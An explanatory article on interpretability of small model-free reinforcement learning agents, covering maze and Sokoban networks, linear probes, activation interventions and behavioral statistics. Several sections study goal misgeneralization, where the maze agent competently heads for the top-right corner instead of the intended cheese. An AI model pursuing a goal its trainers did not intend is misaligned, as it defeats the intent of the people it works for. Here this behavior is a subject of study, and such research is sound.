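# Reverse-engineering trained model-free reinforcement learning agents: methods and limits

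## The agents, their networks and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks one of a fixed set of actions, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward over an episode. In deep reinforcement learning the program is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The trained agent may cross a maze or solve a puzzle very well, but even the people who trained it cannot tell how it does so just by looking at the weights. Reverse-engineering such an agent means working out the computation that turns its observations into actions: what the network stores, where it stores it, and which weights write and read it.

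The policy, the output that matters most for behavior, gives each available action a probability. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a guess at the total reward still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less. The Sokoban agents described below use a discount of 0.97 per step, so a reward of 10 thirty steps away adds about 4 to the value of the present position. Training raises the probability of an action in similar situations when the action turns out better than the value estimate predicted, and lowers it when the action turns out worse.

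### What "model-free" rules out

A model-based agent has a component that predicts what the environment will do next, and consults it before acting. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, starts with the rules of the game and searches through possible moves with a hand-written procedure. Its successor MuZero learns the predicting component from experience but keeps a hand-written search. A model-free agent has no predicting component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, sort agents by whether they have an explicit world model and whether they have an explicit search algorithm. The Sokoban agent they studied has neither.

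The label "model-free" describes how people built and trained the agent, and leaves open what its weights came to compute. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites navigation agents, trained without a model, in which Erik Wijmans and colleagues found something like a map. Whether a map counts as a "world model" depends on the definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since on a loose reading any policy implicitly contains one. A record of where things are represents the state, whereas looking ahead requires something like a transition model, which is a rule for what follows from an action.

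For some agents there is a proof that they must learn a transition model, however their makers trained them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that take a goal as part of their input. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, and the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The proof offers the agent either-or goals and notes which branch it goes for, since the choice reveals which branch is likelier to succeed. From enough such choices an algorithm recovers the probability P of any given transition with an error of at most

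√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.105. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy gives no information about the transitions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban agents, though. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in Sokoban because a box can get permanently stuck. It also assumes an agent that accepts many different goals, and a Sokoban agent has only one. Finding out whether a Sokoban network contains a model of the game therefore requires examining its internals. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found some components of a transition model, well short of a complete one.

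### Channels and kernels

The maze agent and the Sokoban agents all act on a grid, and their networks are convolutional, so they preserve the grid's layout internally. Each convolutional layer has a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers called activations. Each activation's position in the grid corresponds to a region of the input. For example, one channel might have high activations wherever there is a wall, and another only where the agent stands.

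A layer computes its channels from earlier ones with kernels, which are small grids of weights. To find the new value at a square, the layer centers a 3×3 kernel on that square, multiplies each weight by the activation underneath it, and adds up the nine products. If the kernel is 0 everywhere except for a 1 in the middle of its left-hand column, each square's new value is the old value of its left-hand neighbor. For example, if the only nonzero activation in a channel is a 1 in row 3, column 2, this kernel moves it one square to the right, to row 3, column 3.

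If this kernel also has a 1 at its center, the original square keeps its activation, and the result is a line two squares long. Applying the kernel again makes the line three squares long. The middle value is then 2, and networks keep such sums within bounds by passing them through squashing functions. If the off-center weight were −1, the kernel would write a negative number in the neighboring square. The plan-extension kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in their Sokoban network lengthen a path in much the same way, one square at a time.

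A convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position, so a kernel that moves activation to the right does so across the whole board. This makes convolutional weights easier to interpret than separate weights for each position. But a layer needs one kernel for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 1,024 kernels.

### Recurrence and ticks

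A recurrent network carries some activations, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, whereas a purely feedforward network processes each observation independently. The Sokoban agents use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit that uses gates to control its memory, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory consists of channels and whose connections are convolutions.

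Each ConvLSTM layer keeps two stacks of channels, a cell state c and an output h. At every pass it computes four further stacks, i, j, f and o, by applying kernels to the encoded observation, to the output of the layer below and to its own previous output. It then updates its memory square by square:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × j

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

The values of f lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory is kept. The new content is i, which can be positive or negative, and j, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is added. The layer's output is scaled by o, which can also be negative in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues and so flip the output's sign. "Hidden state" loosely covers both c and h. The distinction matters when comparing results, because Bush and colleagues decode plans from the cell state c, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues read them from h.

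The "repeated" in the name refers to ticks, the passes the network makes through its layers before each action. An ordinary recurrent network makes one pass per action. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs all of them three times, with the top layer's output from one tick feeding the bottom layer at the next, so each move involves nine layers of computation in sequence. Since a 3×3 kernel reaches one square, activation can travel up to nine squares through the stack before the agent acts, but only three if it stays within one layer. A mechanism called pool-and-inject provides a shortcut by taking the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeding a mixture of them back in at the next tick, which gives every square a summary of the board. Because the hidden state persists, researchers can hold the agent still at the start of a level and let it run extra ticks, which raises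 its success rate.

### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the internals of the maze network, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained. The agent moves through a randomly generated maze toward a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent sees a 64×64-pixel color image and has five actions: four moves and doing nothing.

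Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, one for each number n from 1 to 15, on mazes in which the cheese lay somewhere in the top-right n×n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly study the network with n = 5, partly because it shows goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal its trainers did not intend. When the cheese is elsewhere, this network sometimes heads for the top-right corner anyway. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes and used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far any one update can shift the policy.

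The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, with no recurrence. Most of the analysis concerns one point about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. The maze is a grid of 25×25 squares, so each position in a channel corresponds to a patch of maze roughly one and a half squares wide. Mini and colleagues convert between the two grids by scaling, so matching an activation to a particular square is only approximate.

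### Sokoban and its two networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. The version these agents play has four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and can push a box one square by moving into it but cannot pull one. If a wall or another box occupies the square beyond the box, nothing moves.

The ban on pulling makes mistakes permanent. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it in either open direction. The box is stuck, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, perhaps dozens of moves before the time limit. A box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but never come off it. Even pushing a box onto a target can lose the level if that box then blocks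 the way for the others. The general form of the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class. An agent that always goes for the nearest reward will therefore often fail, which is why researchers use the game to study planning.

Two separately trained DRC(3,3) networks appear in the literature, and it is easy to mix them up. Bush and colleagues trained one and analyzed it themselves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the other, and the 2025 work on path channels dissects that same network. Both have three layers of 32 channels, or 96 in all, and both learned from the 900,000 "unfiltered" training levels of a public collection called Boxoban. The collection also has medium and hard sets, which Guez and colleagues made by keeping levels that earlier DRC networks had failed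 to solve. The board sizes make convenient names:

| | Maze network | 8×8 Sokoban network | 10×10 Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 64×64 color image | 8×8 board, one of seven symbols per square | 10×10 color image, one pixel per square |
| Actions | four moves, do nothing | four moves, do nothing | four moves |
| Rewards | +10 at the cheese | +1 for a box onto a target, −1 for a box off it, +10 for finishing, −0.01 per step | the same, but −0.1 per step |
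| Training algorithm | PPO | IMPALA | IMPALA |
| Training steps | 200 million | 250 million | 2 billion |

IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm, so it trains a policy and a value estimate together, and it collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The maze network also contains "IMPALA blocks", a convolutional design from the same source that is unrelated to how Langosco and colleagues trained the network.

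The playable area is 8×8 in both Sokoban versions, because the outer ring of the larger board is always wall. However, the 10×10 network had eight times as much training, and its penalty per step is ten times as large. A hundred wasted moves lower its return by 10 points, as much as the bonus for finishing, but lower the 8×8 network's return by only 1. A percentage measured on one network therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other. Agreement between the two is still informative, because different people trained them on different inputs.

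Both agents are small and play the game well. The 8×8 network solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered test set. The 10×10 network has 1.29 million parameters. About 0.8 million are in the dense layer that turns the final hidden state into an action and a value, and fewer than half a million are in the recurrent core, where the planning seems to happen.

### Three grades of claim

The evidence behind claims that a network "represents" a plan or a goal varies widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, places interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. For the maze and Sokoban agents, it helps to distinguish three grades of claim.

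The weakest is a decoding claim, that the activations contain enough information to predict some property. To support it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Bush and colleagues, for example, use the 32 cell-state activations at one square to predict in which direction the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. But a network can carry information that it doesn't use, or that is merely correlated with what it uses. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues used one probe to predict the future directions of boxes and another to predict those of the agent. Their F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses, were 86.4 and 72.3 out of 100. The gap was much wider when the researchers edited the activations to change what each probe predicted. The agent's behavior changed to match in up to 82.5% of cases for boxes and only 20.7% for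 the agent.

Intervention supports the causal claim that changing a representation changes behavior as the explanation predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as causally represented if a simple model m can predict the agent's later actions from its present activations and a hypothetical future state of the board, and if altering those activations alters the later actions as m predicts. The altered actions must match m's prediction because an edit that merely scrambles the network will also change behavior. A low intervention success rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Taufeeque and colleagues later redirected the agent's own movements in 53.2% of cases by editing individual channels instead of following a probe, so part of the earlier failure was due to the probe-based method.

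The strongest claim is a weight-level claim, which identifies the weights that compute the representation and those that use it. An intervention can show that a plan in the hidden state drives the agent without showing how the plan got there. Knowing these weights explains how, and they are the same for every input, whereas an experiment covers only the inputs it was run on.

The grade of evidence can change the conclusion. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find a value for each candidate plan in the 10×10 network. It failed, and they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the best. A year later, after examining the channels and kernels of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues described competing stretches of path that suppress one another until the strongest remains, and likened the strength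 of their activations to a value estimate. The probe's failure was rather weak evidence against search because it only counted against one way of storing value.

### Faithfulness, completeness and partial explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network does, rather than a plausible alternative that would produce the same behavior. For example, Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels in the maze network track the position of the cheese. If these channels contribute only that position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should often make a difference when it is not. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when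 it was elsewhere. The 40% could hardly have been 100%, since a different cheese position often calls for the same next move. The 11% shows that the channels also affect behavior in some way besides tracking the cheese, so the explanation is mostly faithful but incomplete.

Completeness is how much of the target behavior an explanation accounts for. The eleven channels fall short on this criterion too. When Mini and colleagues edited them to indicate a chosen square, the agent went there more often than before, but less reliably than when they put real cheese on the square. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

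Some researchers combine the two ideas. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit (a set of connected components) faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the circuit is removed, and sufficiency is the share that remains when everything else is removed. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 levels when intact, 30 without the circuit, and 60 with only the circuit. Its necessity is then 1 − 30/90, or 0.67, and its sufficiency is 60/90, also 0.67. Sufficiency in this sense is close to completeness as used here. Necessity can be misleading when several parts of a network do the same job, since removing one of them may barely reduce performance.

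A partial explanation covers some of the components or some of the behavior and leaves a known remainder. Explanations are normally partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behavior under study. The most detailed account of a Sokoban agent is also partial, as its abstract says. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the 10×10 network by hand and sorted 75 of them into groups, including the path channels, which represent future moves. They could see no pattern in the other 21. Those channels may do very little, or they may handle situations that nobody has thought to test, and we can't tell which from the number of channels labeled.

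## Choosing an agent and measuring its behavior first

Researchers have made real progress in reverse-engineering only a few policy networks. Those networks share some features, each of which makes a network easier to study but less typical of the agents people most want to understand.

### What makes a good subject

An agent is easier to study when its environment is easy to see. Mini and colleagues chose a maze agent partly because anyone can look at a maze and read the agent's moves as trade-offs between places. The agent sees the whole maze at once, so the analyst doesn't have to reconstruct what it remembers. Most agents outside toy worlds see only part of their surroundings, so their behavior also depends on what they saw earlier. Mini and colleagues' mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares, and an analyst can point to the square where two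 routes split. Small changes to the environment can remove this property. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with randomly placed blocks of wall, which can leave several equally short routes to the cheese and no single square where the agent commits itself.

The agent should also do something that needs explaining. If it always took the shortest path to the cheese, almost any competent maze-solving mechanism could account for its behavior. But an agent chosen for its odd behavior may not be representative. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, and the two with the smallest cheese regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues picked the n = 5 network because they thought it would be interesting, so we can't infer much about how common conflicts between cheese and corner are in other agents from a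 conflict in this one.

The analyst needs the agent's weights and preferably checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Comparing checkpoints shows when an ability appeared. Agents released with both tend to be small research models, like the maze and Sokoban networks.

Finally, both the maze and the Sokoban networks keep the layout of the board in their activations, so an analyst can examine what a network computes about a particular square. Many recurrent agents store only a list of numbers with no spatial layout. A network built as a grid may also be more likely to solve problems in a grid-like way, for example by drawing a path across the board. An agent with a different architecture might store the same plan in a form that is unrecognizable by eye.

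### The maze agent's two destinations

In the first version of the maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward in every maze, so training did not favor either goal. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the agent could still navigate the mazes skillfully, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese, which was the intended goal.

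An obvious remedy is to vary the position of the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on the normal game typically ignored a coin in the middle and ran to the end, but those trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. The n = 5 maze network had similar variety in training by one measure, since its five-by-five cheese region spans 20% of the width of the largest maze. But that region covers only 4% of the maze's area, and the network still misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes that force a choice.

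To find out when it does so, Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no such square and the run is uninformative, because an agent heading for either place would make the same moves. The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so any explanation has to predict the outcome more accurately than always guessing "cheese" would.

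The researchers then used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. The eleven candidate features were mostly distances between landmarks, measured both in a straight line and along the corridors. Six of them individually predicted the outcome better than the constant guess, but they are highly correlated. For example, the straight-line distance and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When features are this correlated, a regression may give one of them a misleading weight, or even the wrong sign, to compensate for another.

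This probably happened in the team's first analysis. Mini and colleagues had reported that the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner, the opposite of what they expected. Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, redid the statistics and looked for features whose weights kept their sign as other features came and went. Three features held up, and together they predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

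| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The weights are all negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when the distances are greater. The model makes about 38% fewer errors than the constant guess. Most of the improvement comes from the cheese's distance to the corner. Dropping either of the other two features lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, partly because each can stand in for the other.

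Besides the regression, hand-edited mazes provide evidence that path distance matters. The team lengthened the corridor between the decision square and the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became reliably less likely to step toward the cheese. Looking at the first step also avoids a flaw in the main statistic. The agent samples its actions from its probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray, even if it is just as inclined to go for the cheese.

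The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is much weaker. This effect would be the most informative of the three, because the behavior of an agent that simply discounts later rewards should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on straight-line distance. But when Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this feature did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to thirteen networks, n = 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. The other two features had negative weights in every network, but this one had a weight of zero in three networks and a positive weight in another. Their conclusion that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese therefore seems too confident.

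The agent's destination depends fairly predictably on the maze's layout, but it is harder to say whether the agent has "two goals". In some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team admits that it first dismissed these cases as exceptions because it had expected to find at least a cheese goal and a corner goal. Grietzer leans toward a description in which several heuristics compete and the context determines how much each one counts. This idea is central to shard theory, the view of trained agents that motivated the project. But Grietzer also sketches a single set of preferences that might produce both of the well-supported effects. In this sketch, the agent gains a little on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Statistics on one choice per maze can't rule out this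 explanation.

### Thinking time and pacing in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the puzzling behavior is that the DRC network solves more levels when it gets extra computation before its first move, as Guez and colleagues found in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). In each extra "thinking step", the network receives the same observation again and updates its hidden state, but its chosen action has no effect on the game. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the effect on the 10×10 network in 2024. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond sixteen. Bush and colleagues found that the 8×8 network also solves more medium and hard levels with up to five thinking steps.

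The extra thinking steps seem to prevent premature pushes. When the 10×10 network gets no thinking steps and fails a level that it solves with six, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra steps also help more on levels with longer solutions.

The 10×10 agent sometimes delays by walking in a cycle, touching no box and ending where it started. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so one would expect training to have eliminated this behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They hypothesized that the cycles give the network time to compute, and tested this against the possibility that they are just mistakes that training hadn't removed.

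Forcing six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers gave the agent N thinking steps when it was about to enter a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training levels. They also trained new networks with an extra action for standing still. The less they penalized this action relative to moving, the more the agents stood still, but the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant. Probe readings of the hidden state also fit the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis doesn't explain every cycle, because the agent also circles until time runs out when a level is already lost and more computation can't help.

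This behavior rules out a policy without memory, which would respond to the same observation the same way every time. It also suggests planning, since a planner could use the extra time to extend or repair its plan, but other slow computations would benefit from extra time too. Activations spread only a limited distance per step, so the network may need several steps to work out which squares connect and which box can reach which target. It could then pick each move by a good rule of thumb, without storing any sequence of future moves. A higher solve rate also doesn't show whether the network searches among alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the thinking time a level needs and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. That is evidence against a search resembling A*, but the network could still use another kind of search.

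### Writing predictions down in advance

Findings like these lead to hypotheses about the network's internals, and it is easy to adjust a hypothesis after seeing the answer. The maze team tried to guard against this. In early 2023, after the team's first round of experiments but before it published the results, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to commit to probabilities, and promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed the team's hunches.

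Some questions translated a behavioral idea into a measurement inside the network. One was whether a linear probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70% accuracy. Another was whether the team could send the agent to a range of chosen places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. Other questions were about which distances would matter at the decision square. One respondent gave the following probabilities that a shorter distance would make the agent more likely to take the cheese, with the other factors held constant. The last column compares them with the regressions.

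| Distance | Probability given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 70% | weak support, absent in the second batch |
| Cheese to decision square, path | 73% | supported |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | supported, the strongest effect |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | 92% | not supported, the sign reversed |
| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 35% | not supported |
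| Decision square to top-right square, path | 32% | not supported |

The respondent got most of the pattern right but was most confident about a factor that the evidence did not support. Grietzer found that the agent's tendency to go for the cheese declined smoothly with distance, whereas another respondent had thought the agent might go for cheese only within about five squares.

Respondents disagreed far more about the network's internals. Those who had read the same facts about training assigned probabilities from 0.5% to 80% to the idea that the network plans toward a single objective, so those facts evidently did little to settle the question.

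The exercise had weaknesses. Several questions asked what the team "will conclude", which made the team the judge of its own predictions, and one respondent refused to give a numerical answer to them. Turner also admits to making no forecast before first editing one of the cheese-tracking channels to redirect the agent. A commenter suggested that the team also write down what it would expect if a given assumption were true and if it were false, because a lone failed prediction is easy to explain away. The pacing experiments suit this format. Thinking steps should replace the cycles if the cycles provide time to compute, but should make no difference if the cycles are clumsiness.

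### What behavior alone can recover

An analyst who can't look inside an agent can still experiment on its surroundings. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrate this on small grid worlds, with about 1,000 simulated runs per experiment. In one of them, an agent walks up a T-shaped corridor to find a reward at the left or right end. Agent A trained only on mazes in which a sand floor meant "left" and a grass floor meant "right", while agent B trained on all four combinations. In mazes that follow A's rule, both agents find the reward at least 98.7% of the time. The difference appears when the experimenter sets the location of the reward independently of the floor. With T for the end the agent goes to and R for the location of the reward, agent A's results are

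P(T = left | R = left) = 0.996

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = 0.536

where "do" means that the experimenter has set the value instead of merely observing it. Agent B scores 0.996 on both. A was following the floor all along. Moving the cheese away from the corner is the same kind of experiment.

Such experiments can also reveal something about an agent's internals. Déletang and colleagues also tested two agents that see a cue at the start of a wide corridor and have to turn left or right at the end. One has a recurrent memory and the other has none, yet both choose correctly at least 97.7% of the time. The agent without memory walks along a different wall depending on the cue, so its position preserves the information. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the recurrent agent still chose correctly 99.6% of the time, but the agent without memory did so at most 10.7% of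 the time. This shows that the recurrent agent stores the cue internally, but not where or in what form. The test also depended on the researchers already suspecting that an agent could use the wall to keep track of the cue.

In richer environments, much of the work is finding out what the agent does. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained model-free recurrent agents to survive in a 96×96 world with food, water and predators, of which the agents see only a 9×11 window. The agents first explore in widening loops and later return by direct routes to food patches they have already found. A regression on these returns showed that the agents prefer patches they have visited recently and eaten from less, and avoid those where they met more predators. Reward curves only partly reveal how such strategies develop. For example, around 20,000 iterations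 into training, the agents switched abruptly from waiting near their starting point to traveling long distances.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behavior that emerges without a world model. Their internal evidence is that a linear decoder can predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state. But the decoder beat chance only in networks that were also trained to report their current position, so "emergent" is too strong a word for this part of the evidence. Above-chance prediction doesn't require a plan either, because the future position of an agent that keeps returning to its starting point is partly predictable from its present position.

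Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, measure how much of a policy an outsider can reconstruct from its play. Their 75 hidden policies are programs that language models wrote for five games, so the correct answer is known, which it never is for a trained network. Twelve language models served as analysts. In each of five rounds, an analyst saw the target play twenty games, could write up to five opponents designed to provoke revealing reactions, and submitted a program meant to copy the target. The score is

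Δ = 1 − D_min / D_0

where D is the average difference between the copy's actions and the target's on unseen games, D_0 is its value for a simple starter program, and D_min is the lowest value the analyst reached in any round. The best analyst, GPT-5, closed 72% of the initial gap and the weakest closed 34%. These figures are not a ceiling, since GPT-5.5 cut its remaining distance from 0.12 to 0.08 when it used more reasoning effort.

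The specially written opponents helped only modestly. They reduced the average remaining distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, and hardly at all for two weaker models. Intervention mattered far more for Déletang and colleagues, probably because their ordinary test mazes never separated the floor from the reward, whereas a varied set of opponents already puts a policy into many different situations.

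Rahmani and colleagues also point out that different programs can behave almost identically in any finite number of games, a limit that even better analysts can't overcome. For example, a Sokoban network that stores a complete route could make the same moves on every test level as one that works out each push afresh from a map of the board. An analyst has to examine the hidden state to tell them apart.

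## Training probes on the hidden state

The standard tool for finding a plan in a network's hidden state is the linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations. Probes are easy to train, but their success is harder to interpret, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the network chooses its actions.

### From a concept to a classifier

The analyst chooses a concept, which is a rule that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, "number of empty targets" is a concept for Sokoban boards, with the classes one, two, three and four. The analyst then runs the agent for many episodes, saves its activations at every step and labels each step with its class.

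Each episode should go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, since a move changes only two or three squares of the board. Splitting shuffled steps would leave most test steps with a near-copy in the training data, so a probe could score well by memorizing levels. Bush and colleagues took their 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes from separate sets of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report tuning their probes on 20% of timesteps, which would make memorization more of a problem if steps from the same episode ended up on both sides of the split.

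The probe has one vector of weights, w_k, for each class k. Given a vector of activations g, it computes a score for each class, called a logit:

l_k = w_k · g

The probe computes a logit for each class by multiplying each activation by its weight for that class and adding up the products. The class with the highest logit is the probe's prediction. To turn the logits into probabilities, the probe raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For example, logits of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.78. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the correct labels get high probabilities, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

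A linear probe is useful because the network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so if the probe can extract a property, the next layer could too. A large classifier with hidden layers of its own might compute the answer itself. Given a complete record of the board, it could learn to solve Sokoban, and its success would not be evidence about the agent's plans. However, a linear probe misses anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

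### Labels from the agent's later behavior

An analyst can label walls and boxes by looking at the board, but can't see the agent's plan there. Bush and colleagues therefore let each episode finish and labeled its steps with what the agent went on to do. A solver's solution would be a poor substitute for these labels because a level usually has several solutions, the agent may be heading for a different one from the solver's, and it fails some levels altogether. A probe trained on solver labels would partly measure how well the agent plays.

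This works particularly well for the Sokoban agent because, once trained, it always takes its most probable action, and Sokoban has no randomness, so the board and the hidden state together determine the rest of the episode. The maze agent samples its actions, so the same kind of label would contain noise that no probe could predict.

Bush and colleagues defined two concepts, each of which gives every square of the board one of five classes (UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER):

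- Agent Approach Direction records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- Box Push Direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

The labels change as the episode proceeds. Suppose the agent pushes a box up off a square at move 10 and pushes another box left off the same square at move 25. The square's Box Push Direction is UP until move 10, then LEFT until move 25, and NEVER after that.

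The concepts track the direction in which the agent moves onto a square and the direction in which a box is pushed off it, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Bush and colleagues also tried the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Probes that read a single square did moderately worse on this agent concept and slightly worse on this box concept than on the original pair. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent probe also predicts the direction in which the agent leaves a square, so the choice of concept could explain some of its weakness relative to their box probe.

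Labeling probe data with the agent's later behavior has two drawbacks. First, if the network represents a plan and later drops it, a probe that reads the plan correctly is marked wrong. Second, a probe can predict behavior even when the network has no plan. For example, if a box can leave its position by only one route, a probe can predict the push fairly well from activations that encode only the walls.

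### Scoring when most squares are NEVER

Accuracy is a misleading score because the agent never uses most of the board again. If 55 of the 64 squares are labeled NEVER, a probe that always predicts NEVER is 86% accurate without decoding anything from the hidden state.

The F1 score deals with this by treating each class separately. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct, recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe finds, and

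F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The probe that always predicts NEVER has a precision of 55/64, or 0.86, and a recall of 1 on that class, so its F1 there is 0.92. Its F1 on each of the other four classes is 0. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all five classes, weighting rare and common classes equally, which gives 0.92/5, or about 0.18.

The real data is at least as imbalanced. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict Box Push Direction from single squares of the raw observation. Its NEVER predictions were correct 93% of the time, but it scored 0 on three of the four directions.

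### What Bush and colleagues decoded

Their smallest probe, which reads the 32 cell-state activations at one square, has 32 × 5 = 160 weights for the five classes, and the same weights serve all 64 squares. A larger version reads the 3×3 patch around the square and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted separate probes to the three layers, each time using the cell state after the last of the three ticks. The training episodes contain about 106,600 steps, or 6.8 million labeled squares, although squares from the same episode are far from independent. Averaging the class scores that they report gives these macro F1 values:

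| Input to the probe | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch | Box, one square | Box, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Cell state, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Five probes fitted from different random starting weights had almost identical scores. This shows that the fitting is stable, but all five probes used the same network, so it does not show whether another training seed would produce a network with the same representation.

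The bottom row is the baseline, a linear probe on a single square of the observation. That square contains one of seven symbols, so the probe can only learn one fixed prediction per symbol, such as the same prediction for every box on every level. The cell state at the same square contains much more information about what will happen there.

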